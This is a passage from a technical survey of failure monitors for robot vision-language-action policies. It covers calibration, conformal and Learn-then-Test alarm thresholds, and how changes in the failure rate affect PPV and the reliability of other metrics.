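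OpenVLA had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060 on the Object suite, where it succeeded in 88 percent of rollouts, and 0.381 on LIBERO-10, where it succeeded in 53 percent. MolmoAct was also better calibrated where it succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. On the Spatial suite, UniVLA succeeded in 97 percent of rollouts but had an ECE of 0.162, mostly because its confidence was too low.

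Some of the low calibration errors may be largely noise. A perfectly calibrated predictor would still have an expected calibration error (ECE) of roughly 0.04 under the plain binned formula, given 500 rollouts, an 88 percent success rate and Zollo and Zemel's 12 bins.

A harsher test compares the token probabilities with a constant forecast that gives every rollout the suite's overall success rate *s*. That forecast has a Brier score of *s*(1 − *s*). The token probabilities scored worse in all 22 settings. The gap was tiny for OpenVLA on Object (0.108 against 0.106) and large on LIBERO-10 (0.398 against 0.249). The comparison slightly favors the constant forecast, because *s* is calculated from the same rollouts used for scoring. Even so, an operator who knew only how often the robot succeeds at this kind of task would have had better probabilities than the policy's own.

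One of the two remedies Zollo and Zemel propose is to reword the instruction in 20 ways, compute the confidence for each wording and average the results. The robot still acts on the original wording. For OpenVLA on Spatial, this lowered the ECE from 0.088 to 0.053. But it brought the Brier score below that of the constant forecast in only three of the 12 settings they tabulate, and by at most 0.001.

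The other remedy is to fit a separate Platt curve for each dimension of the robot's movement, such as wrist rotation or gripper opening. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, and in some settings separate curves cut the ECE by almost 20 percent compared with one shared curve.

They also tracked confidence through the rollout. In six OpenVLA settings, calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse again. The late decline occurs because token probabilities measure certainty about the action, not the outcome. After the robot has knocked over a bottle, for example, the chance of success may be close to zero, but the policy can still assign a high probability to its next movement. Platt scaling can't recover information about the outcome that the token probabilities don't contain.

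### One prediction at every step

A monitor outputs a new prediction each time the policy plans, so its calibration has to be checked at particular moments. Pooling all the steps would count a long rollout many times over. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues define a sequential Brier score for this purpose. Let *h*ₜ be everything observed up to step *t*, *f*(*h*ₜ) the predicted chance of success, and *Y* the final outcome, with 1 for success. (The risk of failure is 1 − *f*, and the score is the same either way.) The score at step *t* is

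BS(*t*) = E[(*f*(*h*ₜ) − *Y*)²].

If a share *q* of the rollouts with the same history go on to succeed, a monitor that gives each of them a success probability of *f* has an expected squared error of (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on the prediction, and the first is zero when *f* = *q*. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is therefore the true chance of success given the history so far.

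In reinforcement learning, a policy's value function is the total reward expected from a given point onwards. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, this is the chance of success, so the value function minimises the sequential Brier score at every step. Retraining the policy changes its value function.

This equivalence matters because reinforcement learning has efficient ways to learn value functions. The ordinary method, which SAFE's recurrent probe uses, trains the prediction at every step towards the final outcome. Temporal-difference (TD) training uses the outcome only at the last step. At each earlier step, it trains the prediction towards the prediction at the next step:

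loss = (*f*(*h*₁) − *f*(*h*₂))² + … + (*f*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *f*(*h*ₜ))² + (*f*(*h*ₜ) − *Y*)², where *t* is now the last step.

Suppose an unusual approach to the cup appears in only two training rollouts, and both lead to a grip that also appears in 200 others, 30 percent of which failed. If both rollouts failed, ordinary training pushes the predicted risk of this approach towards 100 percent, while TD training pushes it towards 30 percent because it also uses the outcomes of the other 200 rollouts with the same grip. However, TD training also spreads a wrong prediction late in the rollout to earlier steps. To keep training stable, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues take the next-step predictions from an older copy of the network, which they update at intervals.

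They compared both kinds of training on four sets of simulated LIBERO-10 rollouts, 532 rollouts on a real WidowX arm and 780 on a real Franka arm. They split each set by task 21 times, each time testing on the tasks left out of training. The table gives results on the unseen tasks for SAFE's recurrent probe. The constant forecast always predicts the overall success rate for that policy and robot, so it is only an approximate reference for the unseen tasks.

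| Policy and data | Brier, constant forecast | Brier, ordinary | Brier, TD | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX | 0.248 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
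| π₀-FAST, real Franka | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

TD training improved the Brier score in five of the six cases. The probe was worse than the constant forecast in four cases with ordinary training, but in only one with TD training. AUROC improved much less consistently. It rose clearly for π₀ and on the Franka arm but fell for OpenVLA and UniVLA in simulation, so better probabilities didn't always mean a better ranking of rollouts.

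Part of the improvement may come from the tuning. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues chose settings that minimised the Brier score for the TD versions, but settings that maximised AUROC for the ordinary SAFE probes. They also report weighting the losses so that successes and failures count equally. This pushes a network to predict probabilities as if half of all rollouts failed, which could explain the poor scores for UniVLA, where only 9 percent of rollouts failed.

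Elapsed time is also a concern on LIBERO, where successful rollouts stop early. The study compares rollouts at equal fractions of their own length, so the halfway point of a failure comes later than that of a success, which gives an advantage to a network that tracks time. This can't explain the gains on the two real robots, where all rollouts of a task last equally long.

The benefit of TD training also depends on the network. For SAFE's simpler probe, retrained to output a probability, TD training changed the Brier score only slightly in most cases and lowered the AUROC on unseen tasks in all six.

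TD training worked well for a recurrent network that reads only OpenVLA's action probabilities, ten for each dimension of movement. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, the network had a Brier score of 0.197 and an AUROC of 0.73, both better than the probes that read internal activations. Simply averaging the chosen tokens' probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.364. The policy's outputs therefore contain information about success, but a monitor needs labelled outcomes to extract it.

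The network trained on LIBERO-10 predicted failures poorly on another robot. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied it to the real WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.413, far worse than the constant forecast's 0.248.

### A threshold from each success's highest score

A monitor with a constant threshold raises an alarm in a rollout exactly when the rollout's highest score crosses the threshold. Split conformal calibration therefore reduces each of the *n* held-out successes to its highest score. For a target false-alarm rate α, it sorts these *n* numbers and sets the threshold at the *k*-th smallest, where

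*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up to a whole number.

With 39 successes and a target of 5 percent, *k* = 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the threshold is the 38th smallest score, or the second largest. Now add a new successful rollout. If it comes from the same conditions as the other 39, its highest score is equally likely to hold any of the 40 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/40, or 5 percent. The argument holds for any score, however crude. (It assumes no ties.)

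The formula also sets a minimum number of successes, which is 19 for a 5 percent target. With only 18 successes, *k* is 19, which is more than the number of scores, so the only valid threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

The 5 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the team could have collected. Any one team has only one set, so its threshold may be too low or too high. With *n* = 39 successes, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(2, 38) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. The rate is above the 5 percent target for about 41 percent of sets and above 10 percent for about 9 percent of them. With 399 successes, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 points.

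The guarantee requires the calibration successes and the new success to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the data. A new task, different lighting or an updated policy can break exchangeability. So can calibrating on twenty near-identical rollouts from one starting position if the robot will later start from many others. Reusing the training rollouts for calibration also breaks it, because a monitor usually gives lower scores to successes it was trained on. Calibration must also treat each whole rollout as one unit, whereas Mahato and Ren set their threshold from single steps.

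### Thresholds that change during the rollout

A constant threshold suits a score that stays level in normal operation. SAFE's summed score grows throughout every rollout, so a constant threshold high enough for the end of a normal rollout would miss a score that is abnormally high near the start.

Both *SAFE* and Xu and colleagues use functional conformal prediction, which builds a time-varying band. The method splits the held-out successful rollouts into two sets. From set A, it computes the average score μₜ at each step and a spread *s*ₜ, such as the largest deviation from the average after dropping the most extreme rollouts. For each rollout in set B, it finds the largest value of (score − μₜ)/*s*ₜ over time. The conformal quantile of these values is *h*, and the alarm threshold at step *t* is the band's upper edge, μₜ + *h* · *s*ₜ.

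Suppose *h* is 1.2, and the average score is 10 with a spread of 4 at step 50, and 30 with a spread of 8 at step 150. The threshold is then 14.8 at step 50 and 39.6 at step 150, so a score of 20 raises an alarm at step 50 but not at step 150.

The guarantee still covers whole rollouts, because the calculation is unchanged except that the score is rescaled. A new successful rollout stays under the band at every step with probability about 1 − α. The band can be less reliable late in a slow successful rollout, because that part of it may be based on only a few rollouts that lasted as long.

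*SAFE* sets its band on successes from tasks that the monitor has seen, then tests the monitor on unseen tasks, where the guarantee doesn't apply. The paper also says that a score outside the band justifies declaring a failure with a nominal confidence of 1 − α, which confuses a calibrated alarm threshold with a calibrated probability. With a 95 percent band, 5 percent of successes raise an alarm, but the share of alarms that are false can be much higher. If 100 of 1,000 rollouts fail and the monitor catches half of them, it raises 50 correct alarms and about 45 false ones.

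A threshold set on successes alone also gives no assurance about missed failures. A monitor that gives each rollout a random number could be calibrated the same way, and with a 5 percent target it would raise alarms on 5 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures. Setting a limit on missed failures requires failed rollouts, and setting a limit on late detections also requires the times when those failures began.

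### Testing a threshold against two targets

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate their monitor, VLA-TuG, on both successful and failed rollouts. They set one target for the false-positive rate and another for the early true-positive rate, the share of failures that trigger an alarm at or before onset. They choose the alarm threshold with Learn-then-Test, a general method for finding settings that meet several error targets at once.

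The method assumes that each candidate threshold misses at least one target, and accepts the threshold only if the calibration data make that assumption implausible. For example, the calibration data might contain 80 successes and 100 failures, with targets of at most 15 percent for the FPR and at least 15 percent for the early-detection rate. One threshold raises alarms on 3 of the successes and catches 39 of the failures early. If its true FPR were 15 percent, the probability of 3 or fewer false alarms would be 0.0013. If its true early-detection rate were 15 percent, the probability of 39 or more early alarms would be below one in a million. The threshold's *p*-value is the larger of the two, 0.0013.

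Trying many thresholds increases the risk that a bad one passes by luck. Podolinsky and colleagues try 181 thresholds, ordered from low to high. They start at 40 points in that order and move up from each until a threshold fails. They accept a threshold only if its *p*-value is at most 0.1/40, or 0.0025. This ensures that, with a probability of at least 90 percent, every accepted threshold meets both targets on new rollouts exchangeable with the calibration set. They use the accepted threshold with the highest early-detection rate on the calibration data. If no threshold is accepted, the method returns none.

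This guarantee is stronger than the conformal one, which holds only on average over calibration sets, but it requires a lot of data. In the example, a fourth false alarm would raise the *p*-value to 0.0047 and the threshold would fail the test, so certifying an FPR of 15 percent requires an observed rate below 4 percent. Certifying 5 percent would take at least 117 successes with no false alarms. On their real robot, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 calibration successes per run, too few to certify an FPR of 30 percent even with no false alarms. They report no Learn-then-Test results for the robot.

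### VLA-TuG on seen and unseen tasks

VLA-TuG reads the activations of a middle layer of the policy, averages them separately for each camera and for the instruction, and passes the result to a small recurrent network. Its training uses failed rollouts only up to the onset of failure. The main tests used the GR00T N1.7 policy on 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark. Of the 2,180 rollouts, 1,258 failed. The held-out tasks were of three kinds: individual new tasks, new combinations of familiar skills and objects, and new skills.

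To measure early detection without choosing a threshold, Podolinsky and colleagues average the early true-positive rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 40 percent. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the start of a rollout would score 20 percent.

| Unseen tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE, recurrent probe |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 47.0 | 41.2 |
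| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| LIBERO-10 with occlusions, π₀.₅ | 47.9 | 34.9 |
| LIBERO-10 with occlusions, GR00T | 47.4 | 51.2 |
| Real robot | 25.8 | 25.1 |

On LIBERO-X, the advantage grows as the test tasks become less like the training tasks, and much of it seems to come from the labels. When Podolinsky and colleagues trained the same network with every step of a failed rollout labelled positive, its score on new skills fell from 39.0 to 21.6. On occluded LIBERO-10 with π₀.₅, however, these whole-rollout labels did slightly better (52.0), though the difference was well within the spread between splits. On the real robot, neither monitor is much better than random alarms.

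The calibration tests used 14 runs on LIBERO-X, each with its own calibration set of 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. In every run where Learn-then-Test certified a threshold, both targets were met on new rollouts of the seen tasks. The table shows the results on unseen tasks for the certified runs only.

| FPR target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | Average FPR, unseen tasks | FPR target met | Early-detection target met |
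|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 9.8% | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 15.5% | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 22.7% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 24.5% | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 43.3% | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 59.2% | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

At an FPR target of 10 percent, the method certified no runs. At the other FPR targets, it abstained on 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. The maximum of 7 partly reflects the study design, because Podolinsky and colleagues report, for each FPR target, the highest early-detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the runs. A team that fixed its own targets in advance could see far more abstentions. Abstentions are still useful because they show the team before deployment that the monitor or the data can't support the rates it wants.

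The paper contrasts these results with conformal thresholds, which met the FPR target on unseen tasks in 0 to 29 percent of runs at the same six targets. (The abstract gives 21 percent as the maximum, but functional conformal prediction met the 15 percent target in 29 percent of runs.) The contrast exaggerates the advantage of Learn-then-Test because the conformal figures cover all 14 runs, including those on which Learn-then-Test abstained, and because Learn-then-Test thresholds are set for an FPR well below the nominal target, which leaves room for the rate to rise on new tasks.

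Learn-then-Test's average FPR was below its 20 percent target, at 10.4 percent on seen tasks and 15.5 percent on unseen ones, and it caught 37 percent of failures on unseen tasks early. A conformal threshold on each rollout's highest score, with a 10 percent target, had average FPRs of 9.3 and 15.6 percent and caught 35 percent early. A team could therefore get much the same alarms by choosing a stricter conformal target. Learn-then-Test adds a justified margin below the target and a check on missed failures, but it is not notably more robust to new tasks.

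The highest-score conformal threshold met its FPR target in only 57 to 71 percent of runs on seen tasks, but this is not a fault either. A method that guarantees the target rate on average can be expected to exceed it in many individual runs, as the Beta distribution for 39 successes illustrates.

The 14 runs cover only ten distinct sets of unseen tasks, so they provide less evidence about unseen tasks than their number suggests. The three runs with new tasks share one set, and the three with new combinations share another. Any bias in Gemini's onset labels also affects the early-detection guarantee.

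Having both targets allows Podolinsky and colleagues to put a floor under the PPV, the share of alarms that are correct. If the FPR is at most α, the early true-positive rate is at least β, and a share π of rollouts fail, then Bayes' rule gives

PPV ≥ πβ/(πβ + (1 − π)α).

When 58 percent of runs fail (π = 0.58), as on LIBERO-X, a threshold with a false alarm rate of at most 20 percent and a detection rate (β) of at least 35 percent ensures that at least 71 percent of alarms are correct. A threshold set using only successful runs can't guarantee any such minimum, because it might detect no failures (β = 0).

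The PPV floor is trivial when both targets are 15 percent, because α and β cancel and the floor equals π, or 58 percent, which is the PPV of random alarms. The monitor's PPV was much higher, at 92.5 percent on seen tasks and 85.8 percent on unseen ones. Across all six pairs of targets, PPV met the floor in every certified run on seen tasks and in 70 to 100 percent of certified runs on unseen tasks. Most of the runs below the floor came from held-out skills whose failure rate differed from that of the calibration set. In the formula, π must be the failure rate of the rollouts on which the monitor will run, so the floor drops when failures are rarer than in calibration.

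## What changes when failures become rarer or more common

Suppose a team improves its policy so that it fails one time in twenty instead of one in two, and most of the monitor's alarms are now false. This can happen even if the monitor hasn't changed, because there are fewer failures to catch and more successes that can trigger false alarms. Operators who see this may well conclude that the monitor has got worse.

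### How the failure rate determines the share of correct alarms

If a monitor watches *N* rollouts and a share π of them fail, it raises *N* · π · TPR correct alarms and *N* · (1 − π) · FPR false ones. The PPV is therefore

PPV = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

The floor that Podolinsky and colleagues put under the PPV is this formula with target rates in place of measured ones. For a monitor with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10, 10,000 rollouts give:

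| Failure rate | Failures | Correct alarms | False alarms | PPV | Failure rate without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,250 | 500 | 89% | 14% |
| 5% | 500 | 425 | 950 | 31% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 85 | 990 | 8% | 0.2% |

The odds that an alarm is correct, meaning the ratio of correct alarms to false ones, are π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR. Here TPR/FPR is 8.5, so an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 8.5 at any failure rate. An alarm with a PPV of 31 percent is still informative, because it raises the probability of failure from 5 percent to 31 percent. Whether that probability justifies stopping the robot depends on the consequences of stopping.

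When failures are rare, the PPV depends mostly on the FPR. At a 1 percent failure rate, this monitor would need an FPR below 0.9 percent for half of its alarms to be correct, and few robot experiments include enough successes to measure a rate that small. On the real stove task, the best monitor from Ahmed and colleagues raised one false alarm in eight successes, which gives an exact 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 53 percent for the FPR. If 5 percent of rollouts failed, FPRs in that interval would give a PPV anywhere from 7 to 92 percent, even if the measured TPR of 0.73 were exactly right.

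### One monitor, seven measures

The next table scores the same monitor with other metrics. AUROC and AUPRC use only whether the monitor raised an alarm. For the Brier score, the monitor predicts the correct failure rate for rollouts with an alarm and for rollouts without one. The robot attempts 60 rollouts an hour.

| Measure | 50% fail | 5% fail | 1% fail | Reference value at 50%, 5% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
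| Accuracy | 0.875 | 0.898 | 0.900 | Never alarming: 0.50, 0.95, 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | Chance: 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.14 | Always alarming: 0.67, 0.10, 0.02 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.07 | Failure rate: 0.50, 0.05, 0.01 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | Chance: 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.009 | Constant forecast: 0.250, 0.048, 0.010 |
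| Alarms per hour | 28.5 | 8.3 | 6.5 | If nothing failed: 6 |

**Accuracy** rises as failures become rarer, even though a smaller share of alarms are correct. At a 5 percent failure rate, this monitor's accuracy is 89.75 percent, compared with 95 percent for a monitor that never raises an alarm. The difference, π · TPR − (1 − π) · FPR, is positive only if more than half of the alarms are correct. For this monitor, that requires a failure rate above 10.5 percent.

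**Balanced accuracy** weights failures and successes equally, so it doesn't change when failures become rarer or more common. Agia reports it for Sentinel whenever the test set has "a non-negligible imbalance" between the two, and Zhang and colleagues call it robust to class imbalance. But a balanced accuracy of 0.875 can describe both a monitor whose alarms are 89 percent correct and one whose alarms are 8 percent correct, depending on the failure rate. Agia's rule is good for comparing monitors, but a paper that follows it should also state the failure rate expected in use and the PPV at that rate.

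**AUROC** has the same strength and weakness. If only FPRs below 1 percent are tolerable, 99 percent of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that nobody would use.

**F1** is the harmonic mean of PPV and TPR, and it leaves out successes without an alarm. F1 falls as failures become rarer because PPV falls, so a drop in F1 between two test sets may come entirely from a lower failure rate.

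AUPRC should be read alongside the failure rate, because a random ranking has an AUPRC equal to that rate. *SAFECAST* (2026), a study of failure detection for VLAs, tested two policies on 2,406 simulated rollouts each. π₀ failed on about 36 percent and OpenVLA on about 71 percent. An AUPRC of 0.70 would be far above chance for π₀ and slightly below chance for OpenVLA.

**The Brier score** appears to improve tenfold as failures become rare, but the constant forecast's score improves even faster. The monitor's score is 56 percent better than the constant forecast's at a 50 percent failure rate, but only 6 percent better at 1 percent. If the monitor keeps predicting the risks it learned when half of the rollouts failed, its Brier score at a 5 percent failure rate is 0.099. This is lower than the 0.109 it had at a 50 percent failure rate, but more than twice the constant forecast's score.

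Operators experience **alarms per hour**, which can also mislead them. As the policy improves, total alarms fall from 28.5 to 6.5 per hour, while false alarms nearly double, from 3 to 5.9. The reference value is the number of alarms per hour the monitor would raise if the robot never failed.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these effects on 30 medical image tasks. They developed classifiers with balanced test data, then made some classes up to ten times as common as others. Without correction, accuracy changed by up to 0.18 and F1 by up to 0.46, while AUROC and balanced accuracy stayed reliable. Cut-offs tuned on the balanced data no longer gave the best results. Of 53 published studies that used the same image data, only one mentioned recalibrating its model.

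### Balanced test sets, steps and pooled tasks

A balanced test set is an efficient way to estimate TPR and FPR because it contains plenty of both failures and successes. It shouldn't be used to estimate PPV, which also depends on how often the robot fails. In Agia's chair experiment, ten failures and ten successes gave a PPV of 0.89. With the same TPR and FPR, the PPV would be 0.30 if the robot failed 5 percent of the time.

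A test set with very few successes gives almost no information about false alarms. In one of Agia's simulated tests, where the robot had to cover an object under altered conditions, the policy succeeded 3 percent of the time. Every monitor in that test raised alarms on either all of the successes or none of them, as would happen if there were only one success.

The failure rate also depends on the unit and the labels, and rates computed in different ways are not interchangeable in the formulas here. Suppose 5 of 100 rollouts fail, every rollout lasts 200 steps, and the label is 1 for the last 20 steps before each failure. The failure rate is 5 percent per rollout but 0.5 percent per step, so a step classifier with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10 has a PPV of only 4 percent. If every step of a failed rollout were labeled 1 instead, and successful rollouts stopped at step 60, 15 percent of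 the steps would be positive.

Pooling tasks hides how much PPV differs between them. If the monitor runs on 1,000 rollouts of a task that fails half the time and 10,000 of a task that fails 1 percent of the time, its pooled PPV is 33 percent, but 89 percent of its alarms are correct on the first task and 8 percent on the second.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran a numerical test of this outside robotics. Their detector looked for price jumps in stock-index futures that marked scheduled economic news. Official calendars show which detections were real, so they could count false ones exactly. They ran one detector on three sets of candidate times:

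| Candidate times | Number | Real events | Detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 18% |

The average PPV of the first two sets, 0.955, was a poor prediction for the third, where the measured PPV was 0.183. The Bayes formula gave 0.177. Across all three sets combined, 41 percent of detections were correct, which is far from the PPV of any single set.

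The formula's success is a little less impressive than it looks because the prediction used an FPR derived from theory and the third set's own TPR, which nobody could know without labels from that set. The TPR also varied, from 0.90 at Federal Reserve meetings to about 0.66 on the inflation dates. If we use only the labels from the first two sets, the predicted PPV is about 0.23, which is still far closer to the observed PPV than 0.955 is.

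A scaling mistake also made the detector fire on about 36 percent of ordinary moments. Testing on the Federal Reserve calendar could not reveal this because the calendar contained no ordinary moments. In a simulation where 2 percent of the candidates were real, correcting the mistake raised the positive predictive value (PPV), the fraction of detections that were real, from 0.053 to 0.882.

### Correcting probabilities for a new failure rate

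These calculations all use the same TPR and FPR in each setting. They assume label shift, meaning that the failure rate changes but the distributions of scores among failures and among successes each stay the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, write this assumption as *p*(*x* | *y*) = *q*(*x* | *y*), where *x* is what the classifier observes, *y* is the outcome, and *p* and *q* are the old and new conditions. They also require every outcome in the new data to occur in the old data, so if a team tracks each kind of failure separately, the assumptions don't allow for entirely new kinds.

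Under label shift, a monitor's probabilities need correcting, but the correction is simple. Let *f*₁(*s*) and *f*₀(*s*) be how common the score *s* is among failures and among successes. By Bayes' rule,

odds of failure given *s* = π/(1 − π) × *f*₁(*s*)/*f*₀(*s*).

Only the first factor changes. If the failure rate goes from π to π′, then

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose a monitor was trained on data in which half of the rollouts failed, and it now predicts a risk of 0.70, which is odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. Correcting for a 5 percent failure rate multiplies these odds by (0.05/0.95)/(0.5/0.5) = 1/19. The new odds are 0.123, so the corrected risk is 0.123/1.123, or about 0.11. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker give the correction for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*.

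On the log-odds scale, this subtracts 2.94 from every prediction, which makes it a Platt correction with a slope of 1. Godau and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a popular method that divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, doesn't compensate for a changed prevalence, because it has no intercept to adjust. When they added an intercept and reweighted the calibration data to the new class shares, calibration error stayed near zero even at a class ratio of ten to one. However, they created the new conditions by leaving out images, so the label shift assumption held by construction. The experiment therefore supports the correction when that assumption holds, but doesn't show how often it holds in practice.

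The "old" failure rate in the formula must be the one that training effectively used. Podolinsky and colleagues' training loss gives positive and negative steps equal total weight, so their old rate is 50 percent of steps, regardless of the share of positive steps in the data.

The correction also requires the old probabilities to be well calibrated, and it can magnify their errors. Suppose the monitor predicts 0.95 when the true risk under the old conditions is 0.90. If the failure rate then falls from 50 to 5 percent, the correction changes these values to 0.50 and 0.32, and the error grows from 5 points to 18. Errors grow this way on high-risk rollouts, where a team would most want a reliable number, and shrink on low-risk ones.

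A conformal threshold set only on successful rollouts needs no correction under label shift. New successes are still exchangeable with the calibration successes, so the limit on the false-alarm rate holds at any failure rate. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proves the general result for prediction sets, which list every outcome the method can't rule out.

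The ordinary conformal method calibrates on all outcomes together and limits only the average error. Suppose its sets contain the true outcome for 98 percent of successes and 82 percent of failures. That is 90 percent on balanced data, but 85 percent if 80 percent of rollouts fail. Podkopaev and Ramdas offer two remedies:

- Weight each calibration example by its outcome's new share divided by its old share. The guarantee is exact if these ratios are known, and holds only in large samples if they are estimated. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) carries the uncertainty about the ratios into the prediction sets.
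- Calibrate separately on each outcome. This requires no ratios and the guarantee is exact, but each threshold rests on less data and more of the sets contain both outcomes.

Robot monitors that calibrate on successes already apply half of the second remedy.

### Estimating the failure rate from the alarms

A team may not know the new failure rate, especially if alarms stop the robot and hide how the rollouts would have ended. It can still count alarms. The share of rollouts with an alarm is

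*A* = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR, so π = (*A* − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

If the example monitor raises alarms on 13.75 percent of rollouts, the estimated failure rate is (0.1375 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10) = 0.05. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lipton and colleagues extend it to many classes by inverting the confusion matrix.

The estimate is much less precise than the alarm count suggests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give its variance as the sum of three parts:

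[*A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + π² · TPR(1 − TPR)/*m* + (1 − π)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/*r*] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where *n* is the number of new rollouts, and *m* and *r* are the numbers of labelled failures and successes behind the TPR and FPR. With 1,000 new rollouts and exactly known error rates, the estimate of 5 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 8 percent. If the team measured the error rates on 100 failures and 100 successes, the interval runs from −3 to 13 percent. Collecting more unlabelled rollouts would hardly help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the FPR. Getting within 2 points would take about 1,500 labelled successes, even with unlimited new rollouts.

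Edwards and colleagues' example has the same weakness. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3 percent of rapid HIV tests were positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error was this large mainly because the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people.

The estimate becomes useless as TPR approaches FPR. For a weak monitor with a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.20, the estimate is uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way, even with 1,000 rollouts and both rates known exactly. If the two rates are equal, the alarm share is the same at every failure rate. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the table can amplify slight errors in it.

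Saerens and colleagues proposed estimating the failure rate from the monitor's probabilities instead of its alarms. Their method starts with the old failure rate and applies the odds correction to every new rollout. The average corrected risk becomes the new estimate of the failure rate, and the procedure repeats until the estimate settles. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes this as maximum likelihood with the classifier's outputs substituted for the true probabilities, so the method depends on good calibration.

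Saerens and colleagues trained small networks on balanced artificial data and tried both methods on sets of 1,000 new cases. Both methods gave estimates too close to 50 percent. When the true share of one class was 10 percent, the average estimate was 14.7 percent with their method and 18.1 percent from counting classifications. When the true share was 90 percent, the estimates were 85.6 and 80.9 percent. The counting method probably erred because they measured the error rates on the training data, where a network makes fewer mistakes than on new data. A robot team that did the same would overestimate a low failure rate. Correcting for the estimated share still raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 percent when the true share was 10 percent, close to the 94.0 percent reached by using the true share.

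### Does the assumption hold for robots?

Agia's box-closing experiment allows a direct check of label shift. The policy failed 9 percent of the time with ordinary boxes and 59 percent of the time with rescaled boxes. Under label shift, each monitor's TPR and FPR should be the same in both sets of trials.

| Monitor | TPR, ordinary | TPR, rescaled | FPR, ordinary | FPR, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
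| STAC | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Consistency of single plans | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Policy's image encoding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

STAC passes. Its alarms on the rescaled boxes imply a failure rate of 59 percent by the formula above, which matches the true rate. The monitor based on image encodings raised an alarm on every rescaled box, and the formula turns this into a failure rate of 426 percent. An impossible estimate is at least a clear sign that the old error rates no longer apply. Pooling both sets would give this monitor an FPR of 0.30, which looks mediocre rather than broken. (The TPRs on ordinary boxes probably rest on few failures, so the rise from 0.25 to 1.00 is less certain than the change in FPR.)

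The assumption can therefore hold for one monitor and fail for another on the same rollouts. Monitors that score unfamiliarity are especially likely to violate it because they also flag successful runs in unfamiliar scenes, as *EqC* (2026), a study of robots that keep learning after deployment, points out. A new camera can have this effect without making the task harder. Suppose it raises the example monitor's FPR from 0.10 to 0.25 while 5 percent of rollouts still fail. The alarm share rises to 28 percent, and the formula gives a failure rate of 24 percent. Correcting the probabilities to that rate would make them worse. The conformal limit on false alarms also stops holding. Even a change of operator can raise the FPR. False alarms increased significantly when Agia calibrated STAC on the human demonstrations instead of the policy's own successes.

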